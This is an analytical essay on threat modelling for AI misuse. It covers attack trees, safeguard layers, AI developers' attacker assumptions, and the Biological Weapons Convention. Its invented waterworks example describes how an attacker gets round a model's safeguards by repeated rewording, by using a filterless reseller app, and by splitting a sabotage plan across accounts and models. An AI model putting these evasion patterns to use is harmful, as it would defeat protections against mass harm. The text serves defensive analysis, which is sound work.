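# Threat modelling for catastrophic AI misuse, and the assumption that attackers will respect safeguards

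## What a threat model is and where it assumes restraint

A threat model is a description of who may attack a system, why, with what resources and access, by what path to harm, and against which defences. Threat modelling comes from computer security, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to judge whether someone could use their products to cause mass harm, for instance by getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. How well a defence works depends on the attacker; a garden gate that keeps out a dog hardly slows a burglar. Someone who calls a system secure without describing the attacker is still assuming one, usually one who behaves much as the designer would.

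Some defences work whatever the attacker thinks of them. Barriers that depend on consent, such as a rule, a licence, a treaty or a refusal that rewording can undo, stop only people who choose to respect them or do not look for a way round them. They have their uses, but it is a mistake to count them as protection against someone who has no reason to consent.

### Origins in computer security

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. In its modern form, given by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of its keys, and the designer should assume that everything else, including the algorithm, is public. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". The principle is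 practical because an army can change a key overnight but cannot replace every cipher machine it owns that quickly. Petitcolas extends it to any security system, arguing that each secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. The designer may still keep the design secret, but must not rely on the enemy's ignorance of it.

Threat modelling as a routine part of software design dates from 1999, when Kohnfelder and Garg gave Microsoft's product teams a scheme called STRIDE in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiation (being able to deny an action because it left no trace), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished a threat, which is something undesirable that could happen, from a vulnerability,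 which is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack, which is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. Shostack, in *20 Years of STRIDE*, calls their paper revolutionary because it was the first to give structure to the search for threats; in earlier work, including his own, experts thought hard and reported what they found. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes a later method that non-experts can use.

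Kohnfelder and Garg also listed threats that software cannot fully handle. They admitted that a product can do very little against a rogue administrator. Another such threat is physical intrusion, which most software designers assume will not happen. Kohnfelder and Garg asked each team to write down which of these threats its product left open and why, which at least lets colleagues dispute the team's assumptions.

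A second tool appeared in December of the same year. In an attack tree, which Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced to programmers with the example of a safe, the attacker's goal stands at the root and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives: a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Schneier calls these OR nodes. At an AND node the attacker must complete every step, as when an eavesdropper has to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. Once the analyst has put a price on each elementary step, the arithmetic is short:

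- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest branch
- cost of an AND node = the sum of the costs of its branches

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person better and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs instead. Raising the employee's pay further would not make the safe any more expensive to open.

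An attack tree is useless until the analyst decides which attackers to consider. Schneier notes that organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, that terrorists may be willing to die, and that bored graduate students seldom resort to bribery or blackmail. Labelling a branch "illegal" therefore rules it out for the students but not for the others. The analyst may not notice a missing branch until someone uses it, and Microsoft's engineers conceded in *Threat Modeling* that there is no well-established measure of a threat model's quality.

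### The parts of a threat model for AI misuse

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. An invented case shows what a threat model of misuse has to contain. A company sells an AI assistant that answers questions about waterworks control equipment, and utilities use it for repairs. A town has dismissed one of its water technicians, who now wants to cut off its supply for several weeks. He understands pumps but not the software that runs them.

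The technician is the threat actor, meaning any person or group the analyst treats as a possible attacker, from a lone novice to a state. AI companies have their own categories of threat actor. His aim needs a separate entry because it determines what losses he will accept. A blackmailer would stop once the attack cost more than the town could pay, but an attacker who wants revenge has no such limit. His resources are some skill, little money, no helpers and a great deal of free time, which a busy security team can easily underestimate.

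The next element is the attacker's access to the model. He might have an ordinary chat account or a connection through the programming interface that software firms use. He might have trusted access, in which a developer gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards. He might have stolen the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. If the model is open-weight, he needs none of these, because anyone can download the parameters, run them and alter them, and the filters on the developer's own servers don't apply.

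The path to harm is usually an AND node, meaning that every step must succeed. The technician must reach the equipment, understand its software, and keep the repair crew from fixing the problem within the hour. The assistant can help only with the software. Shah and colleagues want threat models to describe the most plausible paths and the damage to expect from each, so that evaluators know which of the model's abilities to measure. Evaluators need to estimate the uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system; a later section gives a formula. Uplift depends on both the model and the actor. An engineer at the firm that makes the controllers would gain almost nothing from the assistant, but its help may determine whether the technician's plan works. The number of answers he needs also matters, because each exchange gives the company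 another chance to notice him.

Safeguards come next, meaning any measures intended to stop misuse. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute advises developers to begin by rewriting their own rules as requirements for their safeguards. For example, a usage policy may state that users are not allowed to carry out cyber attacks with the model. The corresponding requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out. A tester can show that this requirement is not met, whereas the policy only states what is permitted and can't be tested. The institute also recommends that developers name the threat actors they have in mind and the assumptions they make.

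The last entry is what the attacker knows about the safeguards. Kerckhoffs's principle applies here with one adjustment, because an AI safeguard has no exact counterpart to a cipher's key, which its owner can keep secret and change. Developers do withhold details of their filters, and this can delay an attacker. But the technician can read what other users have published, and he can learn something about what the filter blocks from each request he sends, so a cautious analyst assumes he understands the defence fairly well before the attack begins.

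### The safeguard layers

Shah and colleagues describe six kinds of measure and the purpose of each. The gaps listed in the right-hand column come partly from their account and partly from the cases in the rest of this section.

| Layer | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Prompts that get the help anyway |
| Capability suppression | Removes the dangerous knowledge from the model | No dependable method so far; may remove useful knowledge too |
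| Monitoring | Detects attempts at misuse, through classifiers, the model's internal activations or human auditors, and triggers a response | Requests that look harmless one at a time |
| Access restrictions | Confine dangerous abilities to vetted users and uses, or cut off users who often set off the monitors | False identities; vetted users who turn |
| Security of the weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model | Irrelevant once the developer has published the weights |
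| Societal readiness | Hardens the targets, for example by patching infrastructure quickly | Targets that nobody has hardened yet |

The AI Security Institute groups the measures differently, into system safeguards that hinder people who already have access, access safeguards that keep threat actors out, and maintenance safeguards that keep the other two effective as attackers learn. Its guidance doesn't cover security against theft of the model, so a developer who follows it still has to examine that part of the threat model.

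A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that defeats its safety training and gets it to give help its safeguards were meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that can be reused for most or all requests in a category of harm, though studies set the exact threshold differently.

No safeguard stops every attack, so developers layer several, a practice called defence in depth. Suppose that each of three layers stops nine attempts in ten. If the layers fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all three, one in ten gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. In an attack tree, layers that an attacker must defeat one after another form an AND node, and their costs add up. If a single route bypasses them all, the attacker has a choice of routes, which is an OR node, and the attack costs only as much as the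 cheaper one. The evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get round the safeguards by the cheapest route.

Measuring how hard a safeguard is to defeat requires attacking it. A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method until something works. Companies therefore use red teams, people or programs that attack a system to show its owner where it fails. Shah and colleagues observe that a real attacker may put in far more effort than any red team. To compensate, they propose giving the testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the safeguards' thresholds. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the defence, so that the testers don't share the builders' blind spots.

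The results can go into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. One kind of safety case is based on evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability, while the other is used when the model has the capability and is based on red-team results. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the second kind. Current methods can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

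### Why catastrophic harm changes the reckoning

A safeguard can stop most of the people who try to misuse a model and still remove little of the risk of catastrophe. For most misuse, the share of people stopped is a reasonable guide to a safeguard's worth. A spam filter that blocks 99 per cent of spammers removes roughly 99 per cent of the nuisance. Catastrophic risk also depends on how likely each attacker is to cause a disaster. It can be calculated by multiplying, for each type of attacker, how many there are, the chance that one gets past the safeguard, and the chance that one who gets past goes on to cause the disaster, then adding the results. In an invented example, a thousand people try to misuse a model. Of these, 990 are curious, angry or showing off, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe if not stopped. The other ten are determined and fairly able, and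 each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. With no safeguard, the first group contributes about 0.001 expected disasters and the second 0.1. A refusal that stops all 990 and none of the ten therefore stops 99 per cent of the people but removes only about 1 per cent of the risk.

A serious objection to this calculation is that the people with the skill to get round a safeguard may be the same people who could do the harm unaided. If so, they gain little uplift, and the unskilled people who would gain most are stopped by a modest barrier. The objection has force wherever the two skills go together, but they need not. Wording a prompt cleverly takes no knowledge of pumps or pathogens, and undergraduates in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got round the refusals of early chatbots with a jailbreak prompt. One patient person can also find a universal jailbreak that a thousand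 others can copy without understanding why it works. How far the objection holds is thus an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether each attacker must beat the defence afresh or one person can beat it for everybody.

Defenders can also correct their mistakes after ordinary harm. A bank that underestimates fraudsters loses some money and tightens its checks. Shah and colleagues point out that for severe harm, the developer has to prepare before there is clear evidence of the danger, so a false assumption about attackers may not get a real test until the harm the developer was trying to prevent occurs.

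### Five forms of the assumption

Threat models can assume restraint in several ways. The five below are a working list that may be incomplete, and only mirror imaging has an established literature. The waterworks assistant can go wrong in all five ways.

**Some threat models assume that the attacker will not look for a gap in the safeguards.** The company filters questions that arrive through its website, but a partner firm resells the assistant inside a telephone app without the filter. The security team knows this and leaves it for next year because the app has few users. The technician has months to spare and tries everything that carries the assistant's name, including the app. Schneier described the same mistake in e-mail encryption. Users at the time worried about whether their keys were long enough, although an intruder could simply record what they typed. He compared lengthening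 the key to driving an enormous stake into the ground and hoping the enemy would run into it, when a lower fence all the way round would work better.

**The team assumes the attacker will give up after a refusal.** In the company's tests, the assistant declines 98 per cent of a list of 500 dangerous questions. The team reads this as 98 per cent protection, which would be right if every attacker asked only once. But if each new wording has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred wordings has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. The true figure could be lower, because real attempts are not independent and persistence may set off a monitor. It could also be higher, because the attacker learns from each refusal which words to avoid.

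**The attacker will obey a rule.** The terms of use limit the assistant to utility employees, and new customers tick a box to confirm that they qualify. The technician ticks it. The company might have good reasons to keep the box, since it informs honest customers and gives lawyers something to cite afterwards. It belongs in the threat model only with a note that anyone willing to lie can get past it with one click.

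**The attacker wants or fears what we do.** The company records each customer's name and address, and its team reasons that nobody would sabotage a town under his own name, but the technician wants the town to know who did it. Intelligence analysts use the term mirror imaging for the error of assuming that an adversary reasons, values and fears as they do. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which grew out of articles for CIA analysts, contains the standard warning in its chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, discounted it because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. In 1998 experts expected fear of American economic sanctions to keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons,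 but India tested them. The governing party had stated its intentions in its election platform, which officials in Washington took for the kind of promise politicians drop once in office. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

The Indian Army made the same error before the Kargil conflict of 1999, according to an article from CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India. The army believed nuclear weapons had ruled out open conflict with Pakistan, so it expected militants to keep infiltrating Kashmir but did not expect a military intrusion. Contrary evidence does not reliably correct such errors. Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, in which settled beliefs about what the enemy wanted prevailed whenever they clashed with reports of its preparations. As a remedy, Heuer suggests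 that a facility that fears terrorists assign someone to draw up actual plans for attacking it. The task gives that person licence to find faults that would embarrass colleagues, which an ordinary review of existing measures does not.

A threat model may assume that the attacker will use one account, one request and one provider. The company's monitor suspends any account that asks three alarming questions, so the technician opens four accounts and breaks his problem into pieces that each read like a repair query. He puts some of them to a rival company's assistant and the rest to an open-weight model on his own computer. Neither company would find anything alarming in its logs. Identity checks can make extra accounts harder to open, and providers can share information about suspicious customers, but neither measure affects the model on his own computer.

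### When restraint is a fair assumption

Most people follow most rules, and a small inconvenience deters many of those who don't. West Germany showed this unintentionally after 1980, when police began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Over the next six years, motorcycle thefts fell by about two thirds, as the criminologists Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott reported in 1989. Thieves who act on impulse seldom have a helmet with them, and few of those deterred seem to have stolen cars instead. Kohnfelder and Garg saw a similar pattern in offices, where users with administrator rights very often caused trouble, but more often than not through carelessness, such as browsing the web while logged in with full powers. A written policy works well for careless people. When harm adds up offender by offender, as in these cases, designing every barrier to stop a fanatic would be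 wasteful.

Deterrence can also work on determined actors when they have something to lose and expect the other side to notice. In 1995 India came close to a nuclear test and pulled back under American pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The analysts of 1998 therefore had more than prejudice behind them, because India had yielded to the United States only three years earlier.

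When a whole conclusion rests on an assumption, Heuer advises asking what could make the assumption out of date and how one would know that this has not already happened. In India's case, two things had changed. A new government was in office; its party had last held power for only 13 days, and it meant to act quickly this time. The Indians had also taken care to avoid the signs the Americans were watching for, which India may have learned from the earlier episode. Jeremiah judged that American protests had probably averted a test in the mid-1990s but had made later surveillance somewhat harder. Asked whether better intelligence could also have prevented the 1998 tests, he said that in his personal opinion it could not.

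## Which attackers AI developers plan for

Several of the largest AI companies have published their assumptions about attackers, so outsiders can ask what could make each assumption out of date, as Heuer advised analysts to do. The assumptions appear in frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will manage the risk of mass harm from its most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published theirs in late 2023, and by mid-2025 more than a dozen firms had one. Few frameworks list the attackers, so a reader has to look for them in the definitions of thresholds, the points at which a company promises stronger protection.

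### From a path to harm to a safeguard requirement

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys how the association's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, usually set thresholds. Some analysts begin with a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that sets off a financial crash, and work back to the points where a model could help. Others begin with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum thinks the best work combines the two approaches.

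The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) divides threat modelling into stages. The developer describes the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete, and writes down its assumptions about the attacker, who may be anyone from a novice to an advanced persistent threat (a skilled, well-funded hacking team). It then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers and at which a model's help would matter most, and chooses tests that measure the model's ability at those steps.

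Analysts at the company that sells the waterworks assistant might start with a town that has no water for several weeks and list the steps that lead there. For the dismissed technician, the control software is the bottleneck. The company would therefore set its threshold at the point where the assistant enables someone with a mechanic's training but no knowledge of the software to disable a plant. To check whether the assistant has reached that point, testers would give it to one group of mechanics and only manuals and a search engine to another, then compare how far each group gets.

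The Forum would call this an enabling capability threshold, because a model that crosses it could make extreme harm possible if the company released it without further safeguards. The model must then meet an acceptable deployment threshold, which concerns the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. To meet it, the company would have to show that a technician who doesn't know the software can't get the dangerous help, so the safeguards are also judged against the technician's abilities. Nobody has measured how much the assistant would help a sabotage unit in a foreign army, and a red team told to behave like the technician won't spend a million dollars on getting past the filter.

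Testers also have to decide what to compare the model with and how much help counts as significant, which the Forum admits is a subjective judgement. Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a new model with whatever is already available. This moving baseline reflects real conditions more closely, but it allows what the Forum calls risk creep, where each new model may add too little to the last to cross the threshold while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company that keeps one may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

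OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some models have hardened defences while others can be broken quickly and cheaply, so a terrorist refused by one model could try another. A rival's weak safeguards are a good reason for a careful company to relax its own only if the rival's model would serve the attacker equally well.

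### RAND's five categories of attacker

Different companies' promises are hard to compare without a common scale. RAND, an American research institute, provided a scale for one kind of attack, model theft, in its 2024 report on securing model weights. The scale sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), roughly the people, time, money and infrastructure that go into a single operation.

RAND's lowest category of attacker, OC1, covers amateurs with a few days and up to about $1,000. OC2 covers opportunistic professionals, comparable to one skilled person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. OC3 covers crime syndicates and insiders, with the equivalent of ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. OC4 covers standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, on the scale of a hundred people, a year and $10 million. OC5 covers top-priority operations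 by the most capable states, with perhaps a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND pairs each category with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, which a developer reaches when its defences can probably stop most attacks of that category.

The scale fits misuse through prompts less well than theft of model weights. A student who is good at wording prompts may get past a chatbot's refusals but be unable to steal a password, and a foreign intelligence service could open ordinary accounts instead of breaking in. A company can also be at different levels for the two routes, protecting its weights well but its chatbot poorly.

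### What the three companies have written

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds, three of which involve people who misuse or steal a model. The lowest concerns known types of chemical and biological weapon, and describes the attackers as "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The next concerns new weapons made by a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches this threshold when it can replace a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world have. At the highest threshold, where AI could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic also includes users "backed by top-tier states" among the attackers.

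Anthropic's commitments are narrower than the list. It puts protection against states among its recommendations for the whole industry, which are separate from what it promises to do itself. At the lowest threshold, it promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the weights. It expects these to be enough but gives no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". At the highest threshold, it promises only to fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

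When Anthropic announced the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, it said it had recognised early on that robustness against misuse by states would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. Earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protection in place in time, but it fears that a developer who stops to build stronger safeguards will leave the lead to less careful ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the rewrite.

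The recommendation about states is also less demanding than it first appears. Anthropic thinks meeting it would take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which is meant for the standard operations of leading state agencies. If a top state made stealing a model a national priority, RAND would class the attack as OC5, which calls for a higher security level.

In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic said the biological threat at that level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. Insiders are back in scope at the policy's highest threshold, where the recommended controls would apply to everyone up to the company's chief executive.

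Anthropic has also had trouble describing an attacker precisely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the companies' wording, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which required that a model "significantly help" threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic conceded that, read literally, many existing models already gave such help, including its own Claude Opus 4.7, which it nevertheless judged to be below the threshold. The wording since May 2026 requires more help, since the model must replace a scarce specialist, but less damage, which need only be comparable to that of COVID-19 rather than "far beyond" it.

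OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons resemble Anthropic's. High covers people with some technical expertise who pursue known weapons, and Critical covers experts developing something new, or a model that can do the whole job without human help. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, as they stood in January 2026, do not mention an attacker. A model is High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or if it can automate the discovery and use of practically important vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers and therefore unfixed) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. These cyber thresholds exclude no attacker, but they also give a red team no standard for how strong an attacker the safeguards must stop, so the company has to set that standard elsewhere.

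Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Its cyber threshold, like OpenAI's, describes only the model's contribution to harm. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses RAND's scale for security. It recommends about SL2 for the biological and cyber thresholds, which corresponds to the lone professional with $10,000, and higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. These are recommended minimums, and Google's actual security may be much better. Google has also written that whether it adopts such measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

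By mid-2026 models had reached or come near the thresholds written for less expert attackers. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 and that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for both biology and cyber. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but at the alert threshold that precedes it, and took precautions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause keeps new models from ordinary users, including novices, but gives no protection against thieves, because the weights exist whether or not the company sells access to them.

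The table places these statements approximately on RAND's ladder, and the placements are least exact for misuse through prompts. OpenAI's cyber thresholds cannot be placed on it because they do not describe an attacker.

| RAND category | Rough means | What the companies have written |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | Days; up to $1,000 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover them in their biological thresholds |
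| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One skilled person for weeks; up to $10,000 | Google DeepMind recommends security at about this level for its biological and cyber thresholds; Anthropic recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" at its lowest threshold |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for months; up to $1 million | Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 security standard |
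| OC4: standard operations of leading hacking institutions | A hundred people for a year; up to $10 million | Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry for new weapons and automated research, without promising it alone |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people for years; up to $1 billion | Anthropic promises research into defences |

### Rating safeguards by deployment and by attacker

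GovAI's 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies judge the safeguards on each major deployment separately, since they often offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers and on different platforms. Companies usually announce instead that a model as a whole has adequate safeguards. If a waterworks assistant were filtered on a website but not in a partner's app, a single verdict would be wrong about one of them.

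Deployment is one of four principles behind GovAI's seven recommendations. GovAI recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless requests and how easily someone can get round them. It also recommends that companies raise their requirements as a model's biological uplift grows, even before it reaches the next threshold, and that they give vetted researchers access to capable models, with extra oversight to make up for any restrictions they lift.

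*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies should commit in advance to the margins that would trigger stronger measures, to leave less room for motivated reasoning after the results arrive. Anthropic already acts between thresholds to some extent. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, yet it introduced protective measures against both kinds.

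GovAI's most ambitious idea is to combine the evidence on model safeguards, access controls and monitoring into composite "safeguard levels". Each level would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against a given type of attacker. A company might then have to say that its public chat service will stop a lone novice but not a funded team. Companies can already make such statements about the theft of model weights by using RAND's security levels.

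Developers have a good technical reason to specify an attacker in every rating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that knowing an attacker's abilities helps a developer see which safeguards the attacker could get around. For example, if a developer removes dangerous biology from a model's training data, an attacker can restore it through the prompt or, if the system allows it, further training. But the attacker must already have the missing knowledge or be able to find it. The measure is therefore strong against a novice and weak against an expert, and a single score would hide that difference.

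GovAI presents its safeguard levels as a sketch. Today's evaluations mostly cover the model's own safeguards and don't address every part of the system around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A level would be only as reliable as its weakest input, and some inputs have no standard test yet.

### Whom to leave out

Most published thresholds focus on people with little expertise. A Frontier Model Forum brief on biosafety found slight variations on the idea that a model must not significantly enable people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The cyber report found the same concern with low-skilled attackers, and a second threshold for models that can carry out whole attacks on their own. It added that the frameworks "generally do not discuss" thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, though these attackers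 may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its Critical level also covers helping "a well-resourced and expert actor" attack hardened targets.

The first argument for concentrating on novices is that a chatbot gives a lone amateur far more uplift than it gives a government laboratory. There are also far more amateurs than governments, and small gains spread over many people can add up. States have other ways to get what they want, so a refusal would hinder them little. A company that tried to hold off an intelligence service with every product would probably fail, and would spend money it could have used to guard against novices. In a worked safety case described in a later section, the attacker is a lone novice.

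The argument is persuasive about each attacker's relative gain, but risk depends on the absolute gain. Suppose a hundred novices each go from no chance of causing a catastrophe to one in ten thousand. Together they add about 0.01 expected catastrophes. A single state programme whose chance the model raises from 10 to 12 per cent adds 0.02. These figures are invented, and the comparison depends on how many states would want such a catastrophe, which is probably very few. An analyst who makes that claim about motives has to defend it with evidence about particular governments. The Forum writes in its cyber report that highly skilled actors "may be more attentive to international norms and values". Some surely are, but a threat model that relied on this would depend on attackers restraining themselves, and the Forum also warns that these actors could do great harm.

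States use AI even when they have other means. FAR.AI notes that states have already used models to conduct cyber attacks, which suggests that they find them useful. States also differ widely in what they can do alone. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons. At that level of capability, the claim that states gain little from AI no longer holds for all states.

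Theft further weakens the division between strong and weak attackers. Anthropic argues for leaving out sophisticated insiders by comparing a few employees with a large number of users. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give every user a model without safeguards, so the argument also has to assume that a thief would keep the weights private. That may well be true of a foreign government, which would lose its advantage by sharing the model. It is much less certain for an employee who has a grievance or believes everybody should have the technology.

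Because Anthropic stated its exclusion and gave a reason, outsiders can dispute the premise and the company can notice when it stops being true. A framework that simply defines its threshold in terms of novices gives them no stated premise to check. The company may have concluded that experts gain too little to matter, in which case it should check again with each new model. It may have concluded that it cannot stop them, which is a reason to ask governments for help and to tell the public that the risk remains. Or it may not have considered the question. Readers cannot tell which, and after a few years the company's own staff may not remember either.

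Even when a company states and defends its decision to exclude some attackers from its threat model, the exclusion may depend on those attackers choosing to cooperate. In its recommendations for the highest threshold, Anthropic writes that developers need security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible industry-wide safety regime", and that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. Rivals who trust each other's safeguards could then spend less on guarding against theft. Anthropic does not specify what would make a regime credible. If members only had to sign an agreement, nothing would protect them from a member who signed and stole weights anyway. The assumption would rest on more than the members' word if inspectors could enter their buildings and had a good chance of catching a cheat.

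## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme that ignored it

If AI companies agreed to trust one another without inspections, they would repeat something governments tried half a century ago. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectorate to check that they comply. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's official papers, expanded its vast secret weapons programme after signing and kept it going for almost twenty years.

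American officials' more serious mistake was to misjudge what the Soviet Union would want. The usual moral is that the West trusted a signature, and some public statements fit it. When President Nixon sent the convention to the Senate in August 1972, he said it would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community", as Byron (2012) recalls in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The confidential papers of the period, however, show much less trust in Soviet promises.

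### What American officials assumed

The United States gave up its biological weapons before any treaty required it. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced them, ordered plans for disposing of the stocks, limited further work to defence and endorsed the aims of a British draft for a convention. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the decision through declassified documents to a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme. Nixon was pleased afterwards that he had given "our house liberals something to think about".

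There were also military reasons to give up biological weapons. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an interagency report, noted that biological agents act only after a delay, which makes them a poor choice when a commander needs quick results. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, sent him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. The president's science advisers recommended giving them up entirely. The United States also had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that he would answer a germ attack with them.

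Officials also had reason to know that nobody could check compliance. Britain had argued in 1968 that strict verification was impossible but that a ban was worth having anyway. Verification is difficult partly because the convention lets members keep biological agents in types and quantities that peaceful work justifies, so an inspector who finds a culture still has to work out what it is for. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

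American officials did not treat Soviet compliance as certain. Wampler's documents show that in 1969 the agencies agreed they needed better intelligence about other countries' weapons. The State Department supported further defensive research partly to guard against technological surprise. Nixon's staff were more cautious about chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more than biological ones. According to summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, in 1972 Nixon ordered a review of the American position in the chemical weapons talks that was to concentrate on verification, and Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" beside an option to ban production. The contrast suggests that Washington wanted proof of compliance mainly where it thought cheating would matter. This evidence is indirect, though, and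 Nixon and Kissinger both left the 1969 decision out of their memoirs.

Most plausibly, Washington accepted a treaty it could not enforce because it thought the Soviet Union would gain little by breaking it. This was mirror imaging, since the United States had judged the weapons by its own needs and applied that judgement to a government that valued them differently. But the interagency group's own report also noted that a small amount of a biological agent could infect a very large area. A Soviet general preparing for a long war might have cared more about that than about the delay.

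### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1973, the year after the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leadership ordered a large expansion of its biological weapons work. Much of this work went to a new organisation called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, including scientists whose published research made their institutes look respectable.

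The clearest early sign of the Soviet programme came from an accident. In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies thought that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, and in 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and animals near the city had died of it, so the official story was not absurd. Meselson, who went to Moscow in 1986 to discuss the outbreak with Soviet officials, took the meat explanation seriously for years. *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, a report in The Moscow Times, states that the official denials lasted ten years.

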